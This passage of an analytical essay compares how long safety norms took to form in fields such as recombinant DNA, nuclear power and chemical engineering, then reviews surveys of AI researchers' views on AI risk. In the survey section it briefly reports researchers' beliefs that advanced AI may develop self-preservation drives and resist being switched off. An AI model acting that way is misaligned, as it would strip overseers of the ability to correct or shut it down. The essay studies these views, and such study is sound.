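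In February 1966, the US Public Health Service required the institutions it funded to have a committee review studies on people in advance. Four months later Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of ethically dubious experiments, many from leading hospitals. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser trace the later steps in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, less than two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. The act required local boards to review federally funded research on people, and each board needed at least one member to represent nonscientific concerns. A national commission set out the underlying principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, and in 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared set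 of regulations, the Common Rule.

The binding rule therefore took 19 years from Nuremberg, and common practice took between 27 and 44, depending on how much research one includes. Measured from Beecher's paper, the act took 8 years and the Common Rule took 25.

Studies that the rules don't cover show most clearly whether researchers now hold the norm of consent without enforcement. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 690,000 users saw in their news feeds for a week to test whether emotions spread between people. It relied on its general terms of use for consent, and as a private company it did not have to follow the Common Rule. Many scientists objected strongly when the results appeared in 2014, so part of the research community held the norm, but it had not stopped the people running the experiment. Aidinoff and Kaiser see a similar gap in AI, where few people, if any, have agreed to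 let developers train systems on their medical records or photographs of their faces.

### Recombinant DNA, and the hazard its rules left out

Molecular biologists moved much faster. By 1974 they could splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a harmless microbe might acquire genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford, David Baltimore of MIT and several colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to halt certain experiments. A conference at Asilomar, California, recommended containment measures in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in June 1976. By Berg's later account, almost everyone observed the halt, so researchers changed their practice before the NIH guidelines existed.

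The halt was unusually easy to accept because it was temporary, covered only some experiments, and stopped a biologist's rivals as well. NIH could also withdraw money from anyone who broke its guidelines. In 1981 it cut the funding of Martin Cline, a UCLA physician who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

Aidinoff and Kaiser think Asilomar only partly deserves its reputation as a triumph of self-regulation. Biologists knew that other people were ready to restrict their work if they didn't do it themselves. On the evening that NIH released its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should be doing recombinant DNA research at all. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn to agree on rules, facing a complete ban on the research if it failed. In February 1977, the city passed an ordinance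 that added a local biohazards committee and regular inspections to what NIH required.

We cannot know whether scientists would have kept taking these precautions without a rule, because NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than feared. The episode shows that scientists can quickly accept a short-lived restriction, but not that they can as quickly adopt a permanent habit of looking for hazards.

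The Asilomar organisers also chose to leave out deliberate misuse, which biologists have been much slower to address. In 2001 an Australian team trying to make mice infertile reported that its engineered mousepox virus killed even some vaccinated mice, which raised the question of whether someone could do the same with smallpox. The US government did not issue a policy requiring federal agencies to review research for this kind of danger until 2012, after a dispute over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. The policy covered only work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, so most biologists would never have had to deal with it.

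Awareness of misuse risks was low among life scientists in the 2000s. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, who study biological weapons policy, held seminars with several hundred life scientists at British universities in the middle of the decade. They found little sign that participants thought their field contributed to the threat of biological weapons or knew the treaty banning them. In an American survey published in 2009, about 15 per cent of nearly 2,000 life scientists had changed their work because of worries about misuse, for instance by dropping a project. Fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, so 15 per cent may well be too high.

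The people involved in both cases were largely from the same profession, with the same training and many of the same funders, so general carefulness among biologists can't explain why containment norms took two years to adopt while misuse is still a marginal concern. A leaking flask endangers the person holding it, but to see the danger in a published mousepox paper, a biologist has to imagine a reader with bad intentions, which takes a security mindset rather than ordinary laboratory care.

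### Nuclear power

When a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977, the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The following February, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor, warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The warning never reached the operators of other plants. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and part of the core melted.

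Dunn had the safety mindset, but his employer gave him no effective way to use it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that this is the usual pattern. In disasters including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew about the hazard beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept their organisations from acting. If that is right, being better at noticing hazards would have made little difference by itself in these cases.

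The nuclear power industry changed quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission reported that October and called above all for a change of attitude, in both the companies and their regulator. In December the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect members' plants. The regulator ordered a long list of changes in 1980. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. This is better evidence of changed practice than anything available for the other fields, because it doesn't rely on self-reports. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry bodies like this as central to improving safety in nuclear power and aviation.

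The term "safety culture" spread in the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their review of what had gone wrong. They did not publish a definition until 1991, 12 years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Later events suggest that some organisations never acquired this attitude to safety. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The company had earlier persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the IAEA concluded that the culture of Japan's nuclear regulator had contributed to the accident. A review by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, cited by the National Academies, faults this regulator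 for being too close to the industry and failing to act on credible warnings. These two failures show that the attitude was still unreliable more than 20 years after Three Mile Island, though they can't establish what most of the industry believes.

### Chemical engineering degrees

The closest precedent for teaching AI students about risk early is process safety, the branch of chemical engineering concerned with preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1985, American chemical companies and their engineers' professional body had set up a centre for process safety. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) reports that universities were slower, with faculty interest becoming visible in surveys only in the early 1990s. A suitable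 undergraduate textbook was published in 1990, and from 1992 a programme supplied teaching modules to any department that joined, though departments were not required to use them.

In 2002, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, counted 167 accidents with reactive chemicals over two decades, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Final T2 Laboratories Explosion Report* (2009). On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, and killed four people. The cooling system had failed during production of a petrol additive. The CSB found that the two owners probably did not know the reaction could run out of control, although they had degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering. Most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically cover this hazard.

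The board recommended a change to the curriculum in September 2009. In October 2011, the body that accredits engineering degrees approved a broader change than the board had requested, covering all the hazards of chemical processes. The board welcomed the broader scope (CSB, 2012). According to *Process Safety in the Classroom*, departments began work on their courses immediately because accreditation reviews would apply the new requirement from 2012. The requirement was approved less than four years after the explosion, but 27 years after Bhopal.

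Whether teaching process safety has become common practice depends on how much teaching one expects. Among departments that answered surveys, the share with a required course in process safety rose from 21 per cent in 2006 to 27 per cent in 2012, 37 per cent in 2014 and 44 per cent in 2023. That is an average gain of less than one and a half percentage points a year, and the rise began before the new requirement. But the requirement doesn't specify a separate course, and most departments put the material into existing ones. By 2022, 97 per cent of responding departments covered process safety in the final-year design project. Departments without a separate course generally expected less of their students, and many didn't expect them to learn some of the skills at all. The surveys were voluntary, so departments that cared about the subject may well have been the most likely to answer.

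Teachers give mundane reasons for the slow pace. The timetable is full, and one department was under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Many lecturers have never worked in industry, and few are eager to teach the course. Ford and colleagues include Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the 1990 textbook and thinks the complaints about finding staff have not changed since then, even though teachers now have far more material and training available. So 33 years of free workshops and better textbooks did not make the subject attractive to lecturers, although an accreditor got it into nearly every degree.

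### University laboratories

University chemistry had written safety rules long before its most famous accident. In 1981 the US National Academy Press published guidance on handling hazardous chemicals in laboratories, and in 1990 the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, drew on it for a binding laboratory standard (OSHA, 2013). On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was drawing a liquid that ignites in air into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Earlier warnings included the death of Karen Wetterhahn, a Dartmouth chemistry professor who died of mercury poisoning in 1997 after an accident in her laboratory. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) begins with her case.

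The rule had achieved so little partly because it concentrated on exposure to harmful substances. An investigator quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *Chemistry-Related Accidents Spur Action* (2013) could find no comprehensive guidance on how an academic laboratory should evaluate the hazards of a new experiment. Enforcement was also weak. UCLA's safety officers knew that researchers did not always wear protective equipment but had no power to penalise them.

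*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) found no sign of fundamental change a decade after the UCLA laboratory fire, which many people had expected to be a turning point. UCLA had spent $20 million on laboratory safety, according to Safety+Health's *Improving academic lab safety*, and the American Chemical Society had declared safety a core value. In one study the review cites, published in 2016, 18 per cent of academic researchers assessed the risks of their work, compared with 43 per cent in industry. In another, 27 per cent of laboratory staff never assessed risks before an experiment. Ménard and Trant also knew of no laboratory head who had lost a job or a grant over a poor safety record.

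Researchers' opinions about safety look much better than their behaviour. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that in a 2012 survey of about 2,400 scientists, 86 per cent thought their laboratory was safe, though nearly half had been injured at work. *From Survey to Action* (2026) surveyed 245 laboratory workers at one American university, and 96 per cent called their laboratory safe, while 52 per cent described its work as moderately or highly risky. Both answers can be true, because people can handle dangerous materials safely. But nearly a third worked in laboratories that keep no record of near misses, and without one it is hard to know how safe a laboratory is. More encouragingly, 85 per cent said their laboratory had written operating procedures.

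There is little sign that younger scientists have better safety habits. In the 2012 survey, 36 per cent of senior scientists said safety took precedence over everything else in their laboratory, but only 12 per cent of junior ones did. The senior scientists may have been describing their intentions, since they spent much less time at the bench. Bechtold (2018) reports that in the same survey, perception of risk did not vary with age, experience or safety training. New students will change very little if a laboratory's habits come mostly from the scientist who runs it, as the apprenticeship system suggests.

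Memory of the accident is fading too. Weizman (2019), in *A Decade Later*, interviewed chemistry students and found that more than 15 per cent had never heard of the UCLA fire or had only a vague idea of it. Those who did remember it most often recalled that Sangji had been working alone, which is wrong, because two postdoctoral researchers came to her aid. The interviews were short and mostly at a single university in the same state system as UCLA, so students elsewhere may well know less.

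Some local efforts have done better. At the University of Minnesota, graduate students have inspected one another's laboratories twice a year since 2012, with early help from the chemical company Dow. Adrahtas, Bresnahan and colleagues (2025) think that safety improved over the decade, as they report in *Semi-Quantitative Indicators of Safety Culture Evolution Through Graduate Researcher Led Initiatives*. The scoring system changed several times and there was no comparison group, so their evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the programme has outlasted its founders, who must have graduated long ago.

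### The intervals compared

| Field | First serious warning | Years to a binding rule | Years to common practice | Attitude without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects (US) | 1947, Nuremberg judgment | 19 | 27 to 44 | Not measured; doubtful where the rules don't apply |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, Berg's letter | 2 | 2 or less | Not measurable, since NIH soon relaxed the rules |
| Misuse of biology (US) | 2001, mousepox paper | 11 | Not reached after 8; little later evidence | Not measured; awareness low in the 2000s |
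| Nuclear power (US) | 1977, Davis-Besse near miss | 3 | About 14 | Not measured; lapses in 2002 and, in Japan, 2011 |
| Process safety in chemical engineering degrees (US) | 1984, Bhopal | 27 | 38 for some coverage; 44% require a course after 39 | Not measured; many teachers still reluctant |
| University laboratories (US) | 1981, published guidance | 9 | Not reached after about 30 | Good in questionnaires, poor in practice |

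The estimate of "decades" is about right for how long safety practices took to become common in most of these fields, but too long for recombinant DNA. The claim about a safety mindset concerns attitudes, and no figure is available from any field for how long those took to change. The available evidence only hints that attitudes change later than practices, if they change at all.

Binding rules took 2 to 27 years to arrive after the first warning, but they came quickly after the accident or scandal that prompted them: two years from the Tuskegee exposé to the National Research Act, under four from the T2 explosion to the new degree requirement, and less than two from Three Mile Island to the regulator's orders. Much of the delay was therefore the wait for a disaster. A serious AI accident might also produce rules within a few years, so the slow pace before one is a poor guide to the pace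 afterwards. But anyone who thinks the first serious AI accident could be irreversible can't plan on learning from it, and has to hope for something more like Asilomar, where researchers agreed on precautions before any accident.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The most important factor in adopting safety norms seems to be an authority that can withhold something researchers need. NIH could withhold grants, the accreditor could withhold approval, and the nuclear regulator could shut a plant. The best evidence from within a single profession is the 2012 laboratory survey. Almost two thirds of British scientists used an official form to assess risk before experiments, which British law requires, while only a quarter of Americans did. More than half of the Americans said they assessed risk informally. The sample wasn't random, and people can complete a form without thinking about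 the risks, but the gap is large and it is hard to see why British chemists would be naturally more cautious. The gap between industrial and academic researchers supports the same conclusion, since a company can discipline a careless employee more easily than a university can discipline a professor.

Researchers have less reason to adopt a safety norm when following it slows their careers and no authority offsets the setback. One graduate student quoted by the National Research Council said "time is thesis", because every hour spent on a hazard assessment delays the degree. The halt on recombinant DNA experiments avoided most of this setback by applying to everyone at once.

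The size of a field matters less than one might expect. About 140 people attended Asilomar, and agreement is easier in a small field. But American nuclear power employed tens of thousands of people and still changed its practice in about 14 years. The number of companies running reactors, a few dozen, mattered more than the number of workers. Each company knew that an accident at another's plant could close its own, and insurers later considered the industry body's inspection ratings when setting premiums.

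A visible accident is neither necessary nor sufficient for a field to change its safety norms. The biologists at Asilomar acted without one, and university chemists changed little after a horrifying one in 2008. Agreement on the hazard isn't sufficient either, since no chemist doubted that a liquid that ignites in air is dangerous. Agreement may matter more for getting a rule written, because officials will struggle to regulate a hazard whose existence experts dispute. Six cases are too few to reliably separate the effects of five possible causes. Recombinant DNA researchers, for example, may well have adopted norms quickly mainly because the restriction was temporary.

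### Fields where no norm formed

These cases may be well known because a norm did form. There must be other fields where someone gave a warning and no norm followed, and leaving them out makes norms seem to form more often and faster than they do.

The objection is sound, and two examples from Aidinoff and Kaiser's chapter support it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because he feared they would help Germany build a bomb. Some refused. He then proposed that journals register papers but delay printing them, which was also hard to run voluntarily. When papers on fission became scarcer in the leading American journal, Soviet physicists noticed and took this to confirm that the subject had military value. Eventually the US government imposed secrecy on the physicists it employed.

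Expert doubts about the polygraph, or lie detector, had little effect outside the courts. An American court rejected polygraph evidence in the early 1920s because scientists had not generally accepted the method. Employers went on using it, and by 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year. This continued until 1988, when Congress passed a law that stopped most private companies from giving the tests.

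A rough calculation shows how much the selection could matter. Four of the six fields in the table reached common practice on a lenient reading, after 27, 2, 14 and 38 years, an average of about 20. The other two had not reached it after about 30 and 8 years of observation. If every field had the same constant chance of getting there in any given year, the best estimate of the average wait would be the total number of years that all the fields waited, divided by the number that succeeded:

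$$\frac{27+2+14+38+30+8}{4}\approx 30.$$

Including the two unfinished cases therefore raises the estimate from 20 years to 30. If chemical engineering counts as unfinished because most departments still require no separate course, the average among successes is 14 years and the corrected estimate is 40. The assumption of a constant chance is false, since accidents change the odds, and these fields are not a random sample. Still, leaving out unfinished cases clearly makes the estimate too low, and adding forgotten failures would raise it further.

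### How AI research compares

AI research resembles recombinant DNA research in that some of its leading researchers warned of the dangers before any catastrophe. But it lacks most of the conditions that made Asilomar work. Companies fund the most advanced research, so no public funder has nearly as much leverage over it as NIH had over recombinant DNA work, and companies that paused would lose revenue as well as the chance to be first. The restriction that safety advocates want is also open-ended, whereas biologists could expect to resume their experiments within a couple of years.

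The comparison with nuclear power is more favourable in one respect. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and a disaster at one would probably lead to regulation of the rest, so they have some reason to watch each other. Simpson and colleagues draw on nuclear power and aviation for advice to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about safety, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Nuclear inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, and it is much less clear what inspectors of an AI company should look for.

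University departments that want to teach AI students about failure will face the obstacles that chemical engineers describe, including full timetables and lecturers without experience of deployed systems. They can't rely on an accreditor as much as chemical engineering departments can, because many people come to AI with degrees that no computing accreditor controls. The material is also less settled than it was in chemical engineering, where runaway reactions were well understood when the accreditor made teaching about them compulsory, and later editions of a 1990 textbook are still in use.

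AI researchers also disagree about what the hazard is, whereas a university chemist and a safety officer may disagree about gloves but agree that fire is dangerous. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to learn from Chernobyl and Challenger, but they reject treating AI itself as a potential disaster because they think this framing draws attention away from how harm arises within particular organisations.

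The incentives in everyday AI research are probably most like those in a university laboratory, except that a careless chemist may get hurt. Harm from an AI system will more often fall on people its designer never meets. The same is true of the misuse of biology, where it took 11 years to get even a narrow rule.

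## How AI researchers' views of risk have changed

AI research is partway through a change of this kind, and several groups have surveyed AI researchers about it. In 2016 about half of those who answered one survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and by 2022 about two thirds did. That is fast compared with most of the earlier cases. But there is much less evidence about what AI researchers do than about what they say, and university chemists spoke well of safety for years while few assessed the risks of their experiments.

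### The rise between 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, and asked how much society should prioritise it compared with now. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) put a similar question to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016.

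| Year | People who took part | Response rate | Answered this question | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 (different definition) | 524 | 17% | Up to 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 | 70% |

On these figures, the whole rise had happened by 2019. But Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of AI safety to making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few researchers would object to a more robust system, so the new wording probably attracted some extra support, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions word for word, so 2016 and 2022 are the best pair to compare. The difference between them is 19 percentage points. Because so few people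 answered, sampling error alone means the true rise could be from about 10 to 28 points.

GPT-3, a language model that came out in 2020 and impressed many researchers, may have contributed to that rise. ChatGPT can't have caused it, because the 2022 survey closed in early August and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November.

By October 2023, researchers had seen the release of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters about AI risk and the first serious moves towards regulation. Their combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people had moved to 2047, from 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 one. Yet the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose by only two points, well within sampling error. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such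 as human extinction, fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

Within about a year, researchers came to think that very powerful AI was much closer, but their stated views on safety hardly changed. This is evidence against expecting impressive new systems to spread a safety mindset by themselves. The flat share may hide some change, though, because the question asks about priority relative to the present. Safety research was getting more attention in 2023 than in 2022, so someone who gave the same answer both times may have wanted it to have a higher priority in 2023.

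Respondents can also want society to prioritise something without acting on it themselves. AI Impacts came closer to asking about conduct when it asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell warns that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In the 2019 survey, only 15 per cent of respondents chose the top level of familiarity with AI safety, the level for people who had worked on the topic. Not every researcher needs to work on safety, but far more wanted the work done than were doing it.

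### Two questions that seem to give opposite answers

The largest survey so far, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, appears to show that AI researchers hardly worry about catastrophe. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and analysed 4,260 of the responses they collected in June and July 2024. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4.3 per cent of those invited.

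The University College London team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk, the danger of AI causing human extinction or something comparably irreversible. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and job losses. Yet in the AI Impacts survey nine months earlier, 58 per cent of researchers had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

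Both results can be right. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation and is nearly certain to flood the next election with fake videos can sincerely name the videos as their main worry. Similarly, homeowners asked what worries them most about their house will often mention the roof or the mortgage. Few will say fire, but most would put the chance of one above zero and pay for insurance.

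When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, its respondents answered much like the London team's. Of eleven scenarios, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. This is good evidence that most of the disagreement comes from the questions and not from who answered them. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey with intermediate wording and an intermediate result, in which 36 per cent of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

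The low rank of existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and coding thousands of them by hand, and notes that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete. Worries about aligning and controlling AI went into a separate category, with 4 per cent, and human disempowerment into another, with 1 per cent. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, together they would make up 8.4 per cent and rank fourth, just behind misinformation. But other concerns can also be merged, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

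The open question is in one respect a better test of a safety mindset than the question about the probability of extinction, because the mindset consists of thinking about failure unprompted and the extinction question names the failure. By this measure researchers do quite well at thinking about harm in general, since only 1.4 per cent wrote that nothing worried them. But their most common answers concern what other people will do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. Fewer researchers mentioned flaws in the systems themselves, with bias at 4.5 per cent, poor performance at 4 per cent and security at 1.2 per cent. Asking how one's own design could cause harm is harder than worrying about criminals. When asked directly in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of the researchers did agree that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the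 world.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys think the results exaggerate researchers' concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from the perspective of people who already expect catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging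 Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has a strong reply to concerns about who responds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents.

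Some researchers, like Dietterich, do refuse to answer because they object to the premise. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people could make up about a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is so high. If it is right and all of them would have given extinction no chance, the share of researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance would fall from 58 to 53 per cent and the median would not change, assuming the remaining non-respondents resemble the people who answered. That assumption, which covers about three quarters of everyone invited, is the bigger uncertainty, since AI Impacts could check it only on characteristics such as gender and place of study.

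Grace's reply about question wording is weaker. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways and got a median of 5 or 10 per cent each time, but every version asked for a percentage. In an earlier forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace answers that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it is still safest to read "5 per cent" as "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", and Grace also treats the numbers as rough.

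Most of these objections matter less for measuring how views have changed. AI Impacts recruited people in much the same way in 2016 and 2022 and asked them the same question about safety research. If concerned researchers were somewhat more likely than others to reply in both years, both figures are too high, but the rise between them is still roughly correct.

### Concern without the vocabulary

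Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety as well as their opinions of it. With 111 respondents, about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed, the survey is much smaller than the others. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme under which Field ran the survey. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently hold both views by thinking that the risks deserve concern but are smaller than people generally claim.

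Researchers' knowledge of AI safety lagged well behind their concern about it. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Some 58 per cent were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Even the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, was unfamiliar to a third.

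Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having read the research. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. If reading changes minds, this is encouraging for teachers. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the link between familiarity and opinion is often weak. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated.

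Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor test of skill. Half of the sample agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which means many of them must hold something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. And 43 per cent hardly knew the term "empirical risk minimisation", a standard name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, though many of them presumably do this every week.

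Field also tested whether a short reading could change opinions. He randomly gave each participant one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about preventing AI misuse. Opinions barely changed, and no warning clearly outperformed the news article. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

### Converts or newcomers

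None of these surveys shows directly whether researchers changed their minds or new people with different views joined the field. AI research grew so fast that newcomers could have shifted the average by 19 points in six years, which would be too short a time in most professions.

Suppose nobody who was in the field in 2016 changed their mind, and the people who left had the same views as those who stayed. If the field grew by 10 per cent a year and lost 5 per cent of its members annually, about 59 per cent of researchers in 2022 had arrived since 2016. For the overall share to reach 68 per cent, 81 per cent of these newcomers would have to want more priority for safety research, which is not implausible. If the field grew by 27 per cent a year, the rate suggested by conference submissions, newcomers would make up about 82 per cent of it, and only 72 per cent of them would need to hold that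 view.

If newcomers produced the whole rise, then in 2022 they should have been 23 to 32 points more likely than veterans to want more safety research. A gap that large would be easy to see, but it is hard to check for in the published results. Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to the probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. This is weak evidence against a cohort effect on support for safety research, because the median answer to the question about bad outcomes has been 5 per cent in every round since 2016, which leaves no rise for newcomers to have produced.

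AI Impacts could probably learn a lot by sorting the 2016 and 2022 answers on safety research by how long each person had worked in AI. Asking the same people again would be better. Some of the researchers surveyed in 2019 had also answered in 2016, so paired answers exist, but the new definition of safety research means they can't be reliably compared on this question. The change in forecasts after 2022 is easier to classify. It was mostly a period effect, because a shift of 13 years in little more than one year is too abrupt to come mainly from new arrivals.

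*Diary of a Doomer*, by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, adds some first-hand detail that the surveys lack. Krueger already feared that AI could cause human extinction when he joined the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He expected his new colleagues to have good reasons not to worry, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or never to have thought about it, and he found that most never had. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as though he were crazy.

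Krueger's supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the founders of deep learning. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book arguing that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, Bengio said that people with such fears read too much science fiction. Krueger disagreed on the group's mailing list and started a discussion of 66 replies, of which he wrote 21 and Bengio 11. By about 2016, as Krueger remembers it, researchers had gone from openly mocking these fears to being politely uninterested. In 2023 many of the field's leaders signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it and has since become one of the best-known advocates of taking that risk seriously.

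Bengio is plainly a convert, and so is Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning who signed. Both were famous before Krueger entered the field, and they resemble the senior geologists whose standing let them accept plate tectonics before their juniors dared to. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, still puts the risk at close to zero, so eminent researchers with the same evidence don't always become converts. Krueger is a newcomer. He was worried about AI before his training, and that worry was a large part of why he chose the field. If many others joined for the same reason, some of the rise in concern didn't come from what they learned in the field.

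By this account, researchers in Krueger's laboratory in 2013 apparently had no private worries to hide. By the summer of 2022, though, two thirds of surveyed researchers privately favoured more safety research, and the burst of public statements came only the next year. That order fits pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep quiet because they think their colleagues disagree, but it is only suggestive without a survey that asks researchers how worried they think their colleagues are. The closest question AI Impacts asked was how far people's concerns about AI stem from misunderstanding the research. In 2023, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", but many of them were probably thinking of the general public rather than their colleagues.

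*Diary of a Doomer* is Krueger's recollection of a single laboratory, and he has spent his career arguing for one side. He quotes at length from an email he wrote at the time, so his account of the mailing list is more reliable than his account of the drinks. He thinks large language models did most to convince researchers that the problems were real. The surveys are only partly consistent with this view, since support for safety research had reached two thirds before ChatGPT and then levelled off. AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024, but its reply to critics in 2025 still described the results as coming soon. The London survey also dates from mid-2024, and AI systems have improved so much since then that all these figures may be out of date.

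### An attempt to set a norm by rule

In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea for its 2020 conference, requiring every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact that covered ethical issues and possible good and bad consequences for society.

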